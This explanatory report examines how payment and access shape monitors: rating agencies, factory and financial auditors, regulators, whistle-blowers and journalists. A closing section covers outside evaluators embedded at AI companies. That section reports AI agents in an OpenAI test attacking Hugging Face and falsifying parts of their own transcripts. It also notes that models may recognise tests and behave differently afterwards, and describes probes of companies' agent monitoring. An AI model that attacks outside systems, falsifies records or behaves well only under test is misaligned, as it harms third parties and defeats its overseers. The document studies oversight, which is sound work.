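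Investors can have their own reasons to want a flattering rating. US insurers need less capital to back highly rated bonds, but riskier bonds pay more interest, so an insurer benefits from a bond with both a high rating and a high yield. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) describes a study of Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay. The agency gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. The study uses the yield as the market's estimate of risk, which avoids waiting for defaults.

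*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which business students played rating analysts. All received the same output from a rating model, but some learned that an important client would gain if the rated company did well, and others that the client would gain if it did badly. The students' ratings leaned towards the client's position, though less so when they expected sophisticated investors to examine their ratings.

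These findings complicate research that treats investor-paid ratings as accurate. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, for example, measures ratings inflation by the gap between S&P's and Egan-Jones's ratings, and assumes in its model that an agency paid by investors doesn't inflate. If Egan-Jones also inflates some ratings, the gap understates S&P's inflation. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that neither payment system produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

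Using rating agencies paid by different parties may still help. S&P, which is paid by issuers, adjusted its ratings more in response to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began covering the same companies, according to the summary in CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014). A principal who can't find an unbiased monitor might therefore do better with two that are biased in different directions than with one.

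### The same factory with a different payer

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. The brand may pay for the audit or make the supplier pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. It compares audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

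Audits reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, after accounting for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may keep looking for the problems he found last time.

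Interviews suggested that neither a supplier's violation rate nor its rate of improvement influenced who paid, which makes it less likely that counts were lower because brands asked suppliers they already trusted to pay. The 8% is small compared with Gujarat, where auditors under the old rules left out about two-thirds of violations. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and they wanted the reports. Payment by the supervised party may do less harm when that party doesn't also control selection.

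Short and colleagues measure only the difference between audits, not how many violations all of them missed. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan where auditors had certified the working conditions only weeks earlier. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of those who died.

An auditor's skills and background mattered about as much as the source of the fee. All-male teams reported the fewest violations, and mixed teams reported about 7% more. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven extra courses reported roughly one more violation per audit. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that they assigned people mainly by language and availability. Some preferred to send the same auditor back because it saved time.

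### Bias without a bribe

The records don't show whether an auditor knowingly hid a problem or persuaded himself that it wasn't one. Laboratory studies can come closer to separating the two. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US firms five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the company role approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor role. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time.

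The auditors had reasons to be strict, since all of them had recently come from Andersen and the consent form they signed mentioned auditor independence and bias. There was no real client, and nobody's fee depended on the answers. A real client they had known for years might influence auditors more, although in real audits they also face lawsuits and reviews by colleagues. Asking participants for their own valuation before they judged the company's accounting made no clear difference, so this simple safeguard may not help much.

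Participants could have consciously played the role they had read about, so Moore and colleagues ran another experiment with 112 people in groups of four, each made up of the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave public valuations, then wrote private ones that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. An adviser who knew that his public figure was slanted therefore had good reason to correct it in private, but the private valuations were still biased towards the client. Although the reward was small, advisers had nothing to gain by forgoing it. The participants were mostly in their twenties and weren't professional auditors.

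Disclosure may not cure this kind of bias. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. According to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, disclosing such a conflict can increase the bias, partly because advisers feel morally entitled to exaggerate once they have warned the people they advise. Those people may not discount the advice enough. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* points to the anchoring effect, in which a number people have heard keeps influencing their judgement even when they have reason to ignore it.

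Auditors can lose their licence, so they have less freedom to exaggerate than the advisers in the coin-jar experiment. But disclosure has another weakness in auditing, because when every company pays its own auditor, disclosing the payment doesn't help investors tell which accounts to distrust. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator who can replace an auditor that has a large stake in the client.

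### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit regulator

The US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it makes independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing auditors. The lead audit partner has to change every five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit during the previous year. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the managers who prepare the accounts have less control over the process.

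Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* concluded that the limits on auditors' other services seemed to be working, but that the rules still let rating agencies earn a lot from such services. Moody's reported $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from its analytics business. Companies that buy other services from a rating agency tend to get better ratings from it than from its competitors.

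Dyck and colleagues calculate how much Sarbanes-Oxley would have to reduce fraud to justify its cost, though they can't say whether it reduced fraud at all. They put compliance costs at no more than $19.9 billion a year. Reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would save shareholders about $25 billion, more than covering that cost. The calculation depends on rough estimates of what a hidden fraud costs, and it leaves out losses to employees and lenders.

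Changing the audit partner ends a personal relationship, but the firm still risks losing the same client. The new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered making companies change audit firms in 2011 but never required it. Short and colleagues note that California makes companies that report greenhouse gas emissions change verification firms every six years. Andersen's collapse is an imperfect guide to the effects of such a rule because it took companies by surprise. Managers who know when a new auditor will arrive have time to tidy up their accounts.

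The PCAOB also inspects the work of audit firms, so a partner has to worry about the regulator as well as the client. Erinc, in a thesis chapter written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies prefer auditors that do better in these inspections, so good results may also attract business. Some clients evidently want a credible audit, although others may still look for a lenient one.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, undermined the inspections. Its results had been poor, and from 2015 it hired PCAOB staff who brought confidential information about which audits the regulator planned to inspect. According to prosecutors, a PCAOB employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG passed on later lists. KPMG partners went back over the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a partner who had been tipped off about an inspection reported the tip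 within the firm. The US securities regulator fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

Once KPMG had the list of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, it could improve those audits and knew that its others would not be inspected that year. The PCAOB did not depend on KPMG for money, but jobs at KPMG for PCAOB staff gave the firm access to confidential information.

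Moore and colleagues argue that political support for such remedies tends to fade because public attention to auditors' conflicts of interest rises after a scandal and then falls, while the accounting firms, which have more at stake, keep lobbying.

### Inspectors who stay

Overseers can station monitors at a site permanently instead of sending them for brief inspections, much as embedded evaluators would work at an AI company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They can walk around the plant, attend meetings and talk to operators every day, so they notice things that a visitor would miss. The commission pays them and limits how long they can stay at one plant.

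In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed, and signs of the acid had been visible for years. The inspectors may have grown so used to the signs that they seemed normal. But headquarters staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The owner's interests had influenced even officials far from the plant, so keeping inspectors at a distance would not have solved the problem.

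Large US banks have had examiners working in their offices for similar reasons. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to challenge them. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. The report relied on interviews, so it can't show how common this was or whether examiners based elsewhere would have been tougher. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors who visited banks in rotation were also lenient.

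Resident inspectors and bank examiners work for the regulator, but under delegated certification, employees of the supervised company do part of the regulator's job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing staff approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, because the agency has too few engineers and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better. Boeing pays these employees and controls their careers.

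The FAA delegated much of the review of MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor, to Boeing employees. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees doing such work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

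Pressure was only part of the problem, since even an FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing could not have assessed a change that nobody had explained. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them, but Boeing still pays their salaries.

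## Evidence on employees and journalists as detectors of wrongdoing

Auditors and financial regulators were the first to expose only about one in six of the large US corporate frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light between 1996 and 2004. Dyck and colleagues found this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by reading about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it, which was not always the person who became famous for doing so. For example, the press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistle-blower, but the researchers credit a reporter at the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

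### Who exposed large frauds

The 216 cases come from shareholder lawsuits against US companies with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues left out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, because companies often pay small sums to end suits without merit. In 64 cases the company's managers or directors revealed the problem themselves, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

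| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Press | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% | 8% |

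Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern to each group's access to information and what it gains from using it. An employee may come across a fraud while doing her job, whereas a short seller has to search for it in published accounts. They estimate that inside access made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud, and that a direct financial reward made it 23 points more likely. When they gave larger frauds more weight, access no longer made a clear difference, perhaps because a large fraud is worth a long search.

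Auditors also have inside access, but they exposed fewer frauds than employees did. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud, half lost the client around the same time, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed the fraud. The auditors who exposed fraud were also not clearly better at winning new clients afterwards.

### Frauds missing from the count

These shares cover only the frauds that came to light. If about two-thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden, as the aftermath of Andersen's collapse suggests, many of the people who know about it may be employees who decided to keep quiet. They also leave out frauds that a board stopped early and frauds that managers never attempted for fear of being caught.

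A monitor that accounts for a small share of exposed frauds may therefore still be useful. Suppose audits deter 50 managers from committing fraud and catch five others, while employees deter nobody and catch ten. A count of exposed frauds would make employees look twice as valuable as auditors.

The table may also understate the role of employees. Dyck and colleagues credit the press only when an article attributes its information to nobody else, but the reporter may have received a tip from an employee and not disclosed it. If employees had secretly provided half of the 20 cases credited to the press, their share would be 24% instead of 17%.

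### What happens to employees who report

Dyck and colleagues looked more closely at 27 cases that employees had exposed. The employees stayed anonymous in ten of them. In 14 of the other 17, they said the company had fired them, forced them out or sharply changed their responsibilities. Jim Alderson, who reported the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years, although his lawsuit eventually brought him $70 million.

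Alderson sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied more than 5,000 such suits and searched public records on up to 1,168 of the employees who brought them. They compared these employees with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had done similar jobs.

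The whistle-blowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower than their colleagues', or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap remained ten years after the suit. But a whistle-blower could expect a reward of about $140,000. The researchers found no meaningful increase in divorces or trouble with the law. Among 89 whistle-blowers with profiles on a professional networking site, about half moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

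These results are much less bleak than those for the 17 named employees, but they may understate the damage. Dey and colleagues measured income by the median income of a person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss. People whose careers have collapsed may also be less likely to keep an online profile. The $140,000 is an average, and an employee whose suit fails gets nothing.

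Retaliation was also common in this larger sample. In their lawsuits, the employees reported being fired in more than a third of cases, facing no retaliation in only 21%, and seeing the company open an internal investigation in just 6%. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, but they are compatible with the career data, since an employee can be fired for reporting and find another job within a year.

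Both studies leave out employees who expected worse treatment and stayed silent. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that workers who want to report wrongdoing risk reprisals and may also be unsure what their non-disclosure agreements allow.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also gave employees some protection against dismissal and required companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before the act and 13% of those that ended after it. The second figure rests on only five cases, so the fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the increase that the act's supporters wanted. Even if the law protects an employee's current job, her colleagues can still shun her and other companies can still refuse to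 hire her.

### Whether rewards bring more reports

Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds in that sample, but only 19 of the 135 in other industries. Health-care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry, but 17 cases are too few to rule out other differences between health care and other industries as the cause.

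Dey and colleagues had a better test, because three federal appeals court decisions, issued at different times, made suits more rewarding for whistle-blowers in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%.

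Rewards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth describes research by Lee, who found that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's reward programme, which began in 2011, had a similar effect. If 10% of companies would otherwise commit fraud, a 7% reduction would lower that to 9.3%.

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether money weakens the wish to do the right thing. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, under certain conditions, participants reported less with a reward scheme than without one. The court decisions are better evidence about the False Claims Act than these experiments, because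 they involved real employers and large sums. But they changed the size of an existing reward, so they can't show what happens when a government introduces rewards for the first time.

### False and late reports

Critics fear that rewards attract false accusations. In an earlier draft, Dey and colleagues reported that only 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. If the extra 6.9% of suits had all been worthless, the share settled should have fallen to about 28%, but it rose.

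The rise in settlements does not prove that the accusations were better founded. One of the court decisions gave whistle-blowers more power to negotiate settlements, and the others raised the damages or penalties that companies faced. Both changes could have led more companies to settle. The time the Justice Department spent on cases is stronger evidence. The department can drop a weak case early, but it spent longer on the average case.

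Dyck and colleagues also found that shareholder suits were less often frivolous in health care than elsewhere. This finding supports rewards less than it seems to. Shareholders' lawyers filed those suits, not employees seeking rewards, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether employees lie.

The SEC's own figures are also hard to interpret. From fiscal year 2021 to the publication of JD Supra's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting*, the agency received more than 42,000 tips and made more than 260 awards, or about one for every 160 tips. This ratio doesn't measure how many tips were false, because an honest tip can lead nowhere. *False Narratives*, which defends rewards, points out that the SEC had barred only five people for frivolous claims. But the SEC reserves this punishment for serious abuse, so five is the minimum number of people who made such claims.

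The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that the SEC was denying more claims for awards. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi explain that the SEC invites claims after every case that brings in more than $1 million, including cases that began without a whistle-blower. The number of denials therefore doesn't measure how many reports were false.

A reward based on the money recovered can also tempt an employee to wait while the fraud grows. If a company overcharges the government by $1 million a month, each month she waits could add $150,000 to $300,000 to her reward, though she risks losing the whole reward if a colleague reports first. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and according to the law firm Outten & Golden it did so eight times in the 2025 fiscal year, up from three the year before. These numbers cover only people who won an award, so they don't show how often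 employees wait or whether they would have reported sooner without a reward.

Another worry about rewards is that employees will go straight to the government and give their employer no chance to fix the problem. About half of the whistle-blowers in the False Claims Act suits had first reported internally, and that share did not fall when the rewards grew. Iwasaki (2025) also argues in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that rewards do little to discourage internal reports. He asked survey respondents to imagine working for a carmaker that had left an emissions device out of its new cars, and people may not do what they say they would.

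Very large rewards might still do harm that neither study would detect. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which managers who fear whistleblowing stop telling employees about defects. The employees can then neither fix nor report them. No lawsuit would follow, so lawsuit records would not show the problem.

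Rewards may also expose some kinds of wrongdoing more readily than others. Jochnowitz and colleagues, who are lawyers for whistle-blowers, analysed about 3,150 SEC cases from 2011 to 2025. Cases involving poor record-keeping accounted for about 60% of the $55.8 billion in penalties, and insider trading cases for about 1%. The lawyers suggest that employees can document misconduct that leaves a paper trail inside one company, but seldom see market manipulation that involves several companies. However, the SEC doesn't reveal which cases began with a tip, and some of the record-keeping penalties came from its own campaign against unrecorded messages on apps such as WhatsApp. The pattern may therefore reflect the SEC's priorities as much as the effect of rewards.

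In March 2026, the US Treasury proposed rules for awards of 10% to 30% for tips about money laundering and sanctions breaches (InvestmentNews, *Treasury moves to formalize whistleblower payouts tied to financial crime tips*, 2026). All these programmes pay for information about particular legal violations, so an employee who reports a dangerous practice that breaks none of those laws gets no reward.

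### Answers that prove nothing about one person

An employer can also learn more by making it safer for people to report wrongdoing. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) tested a way to do this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They phoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. According to the researchers' account on VoxDev, senior managers agreed to the survey because they wanted to know how widespread the problem was.

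The researchers asked some workers directly and recorded their answers unchanged. For others they used "hard garbling", in which the survey automatically records a random share of workers as having complained, whatever they answer. A worker who did complain can then say that the computer generated the complaint. The method applies the theory of blurred complaints to the survey records, so it protects workers even if a supervisor sees the file.

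Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 1,000 workers report harassment and that the survey changes 20% of the other answers to "yes". The file then contains 248 complaints, of which 188 are artificial. A supervisor who finds a worker's name among them can infer only a 24% chance that she complained. The researchers can still work out the true share of complaints, because they know the share *g* of "no" answers that the survey changes:

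true share = (recorded share − *g*) / (1 − *g*) = (0.248 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.06

Garbling greatly increased reports of harassment. The percentages in the table's middle column come from the latest version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Reported with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
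| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |

Direct questions would have missed about three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under garbling. The true rates may be higher, since some workers may have stayed silent even with this protection. Nobody could check the answers independently, the way engineering colleges in Gujarat checked smoke readings, so some of the extra reports could be false. But a worker had little to gain from inventing one, because no single answer could get her supervisor punished.

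Boudreau and colleagues also tried building rapport with workers before the sensitive questions, and not recording which team a worker belonged to. Neither clearly increased reporting, and without the team, the company could not tell where the harassment was happening. When teams were recorded, they found that the problem was not limited to a few managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams, which makes an open complaint riskier.

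Garbling makes estimates less precise. In the invented example, the margin of error is more than twice what it would be if 1,000 workers had answered directly and honestly, so a company needs a large survey or repeated ones. The company also can't discipline a supervisor over one recorded complaint, but it can use the results to decide where to train managers or send investigators, who must then find their own evidence.

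### Why journalists expose fraud

Journalists gain more from exposing a fraud than most employees do. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had broken a story about fraud with 154 others in similar posts at the same publications. Within a year, 18% of the first group had moved to better jobs and none to worse ones, though 18% is only three people. In the comparison group, 10% had moved to better jobs and 12% to worse ones.

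The press exposed 13% of all frauds but 23% when larger ones count for more, probably because a scoop about a famous company helps a journalist's career most. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal broke half of the press's 20 stories. Other newspapers may lack the reputation to make fraud accusations credible, or may depend too much on a few advertisers. Even large publications face pressure. When Fortune was preparing a critical article on Enron, three Enron executives flew to New York to persuade the editors that the reporter was wrong.

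Specialist publications also broke some of the stories. The Cancer Letter exposed a case at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Inside Radio exposed one at the broadcaster Cumulus Media. Their reporters may have known their industries well enough to notice what a general business reporter would have missed.

### Towns that lose their newspaper

National newspapers seldom write about a leaking factory in a small town, so Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied how companies behaved after a local newspaper in the United States closed. Violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1%, and penalties rose by 15.2%. If both figures refer to totals, the average penalty per violation rose by about 14%, which suggests that violations became more serious rather than much more frequent.

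Newspapers often close in places with struggling economies, where companies might break more rules anyway. Heese and colleagues report that neither local economic conditions nor the local level of fraud explains the result. Another possible problem is that they could count only violations that led to official action. If local reporters had also been alerting regulators, more violations would have gone undetected after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than 1.1%.

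Heese, quoted in Talking Biz News, argues that without local coverage a company can pay a fine and keep its reputation. On this view, a newspaper that discovers no violations itself can still discourage them by telling local people about the ones regulators find.

### Audits on Brazilian radio

Brazil provides a clearer case of the press adding to the work of auditors. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with those that had similar levels of corruption but whose audits came out afterwards.

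Publishing an audit before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by an average of 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, according to EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*. The effect differed greatly between honest and corrupt mayors, with each additional violation in a published audit reducing the chance of re-election by 7 points. The average municipality had 1.74 violations, so if the effect is linear, publishing a clean audit improved a mayor's chances by about 9 points, while publishing one with three violations reduced them by about 12.

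The audits affected elections more in municipalities with local radio. Newspapers had few readers in much of Brazil, and 27% of municipalities had a local AM radio station. According to the research network J-PAL, mayors with three violations were 16 percentage points less likely to win re-election if their municipality had a local station than if it did not. The government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, but radio stations were not distributed at random. Municipalities with a station may also have had better-informed voters or stronger opposition parties, so the evidence for the effect of radio is weaker than for the effect of the audits.

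The auditors in Brazil detected the wrongdoing, and radio stations reported their findings to voters. A mayor who could not influence the auditors might still have escaped the consequences if nobody had broadcast those findings.

### What silence cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and media owners on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori's government. He kept careful records and made people sign contracts for their bribes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the size of the bribes. Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times as much as he paid a judge or a politician. One channel cost him five times as much as all the opposition politicians he bribed combined.

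McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos was willing to pay the most to remove it. The bribes only partly support this, because a bribe shows only the minimum that the recipient's cooperation was worth to Montesinos. A judge who took a small bribe may have been valuable to him but cheap to buy. Judges' bribes were one and a half to four times their official salaries, according to a passage from the article quoted in Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*, while a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a rich channel owner.

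One station's contract gave Montesinos direct control over its daily news programmes. This gave him more complete control than suppressing a single story, because he didn't need to know in advance which stories would be damaging. But in September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bought, broadcast a leaked video of him bribing an opposition congressman, and Fujimori's government collapsed within months.

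### Sources and publishers

The Canal N broadcast needed both a leak and a channel willing to show it. Employees have the inside knowledge and journalists can publish it, but employees take the greater risk because the company can dismiss them and not the reporter. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers it suspected of leaking.

If employees are too frightened to talk, journalists also lose many of their stories. At such a company, a reporter who works from public records or industry knowledge contributes more to detection than one who waits for a leak. When local newspapers close, employees lose one of the places they could take concerns that managers and regulators ignored.

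Measures that protect an employee can also make her report less useful to a journalist. The garment workers were safer because no single answer proved anything, but this also meant that no newspaper could have named a supervisor based on one answer. Journalists want specific documents they can check, and these may reveal who leaked them.

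## Case reports of outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators of frontier AI models saw little of the companies that built them. A company gave evaluators a few days or weeks to test a nearly finished model, and they reported the results. Some companies now let evaluators read internal documents, question staff and work in their offices. Only a handful of these arrangements have existed, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies and evaluators involved.

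### From finished models to internal access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests how much AI models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on such tests since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator who wants to test an OpenAI or Anthropic model before its release needs an invitation.

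Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to an evaluator quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and cut back its plans to fit, but then got only four days.

More time for testing would not solve every problem, because a company's own staff and software use a model long before the public does. According to its list of updates, METR was already arguing in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, warns that a deceptive model could behave well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. Evaluators therefore want to see how a model works internally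 and what its training rewarded. Apollo Research argues that outsiders could examine sensitive training records and publish only their conclusion, which would support a developer's claims without revealing its secrets.

METR's access to AI companies grew in steps. In early 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the risk that its model might sabotage work, and commented on what the public version left out. In March a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company's situation rather than a single product.

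Evaluators' right to publish did not grow as fast as their access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about it. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. The researchers saw code and documentation, always with an escort, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier work, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

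### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The main model involved was internal, so a test timed to a public release might never have covered it. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three investigators worked and what they could not check.

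The agreement of 29 July gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices, but they spent six days there over three visits because they pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of an intrusion, which was likely to miss agents that knew about the attack but took no part. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack took shape. Some of these were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. More than three-quarters of the transcripts arrived less than two weeks before publication, and the investigators revised their report significantly as the data improved.

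To test whether the new set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This resembles a back-check, except that both sets of records came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's account, which OpenAI did not control, gives the same date for the end of the attack.

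OpenAI also influenced the inquiry's scope. The parties agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had said that agents had used such message boards in training since May and that a breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators were not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

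The outside evaluators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't take data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for it. They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Unlike a fee, that access can't be used to pay salaries. But METR has disclosed elsewhere, as NPR reported, that free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

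The investigators used most of their free access to read transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

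The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the models involved in the incident. A model might misread copies of itself in ways that another developer's model would not. Repeating part of the analysis with a different model would have been an easy way to test this. The records were also not fully reliable, since the agents under investigation had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

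OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

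In a footnote, they add that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this influence is to their credit, but readers can't tell which sentences it changed. The footnote is also the clearest evidence in this case that control over access can affect a report without anyone making a threat.

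### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI agreed within days. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who described the private negotiations to Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

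The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, which is plausible because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Technology companies routinely forbid contractors to share confidential information.

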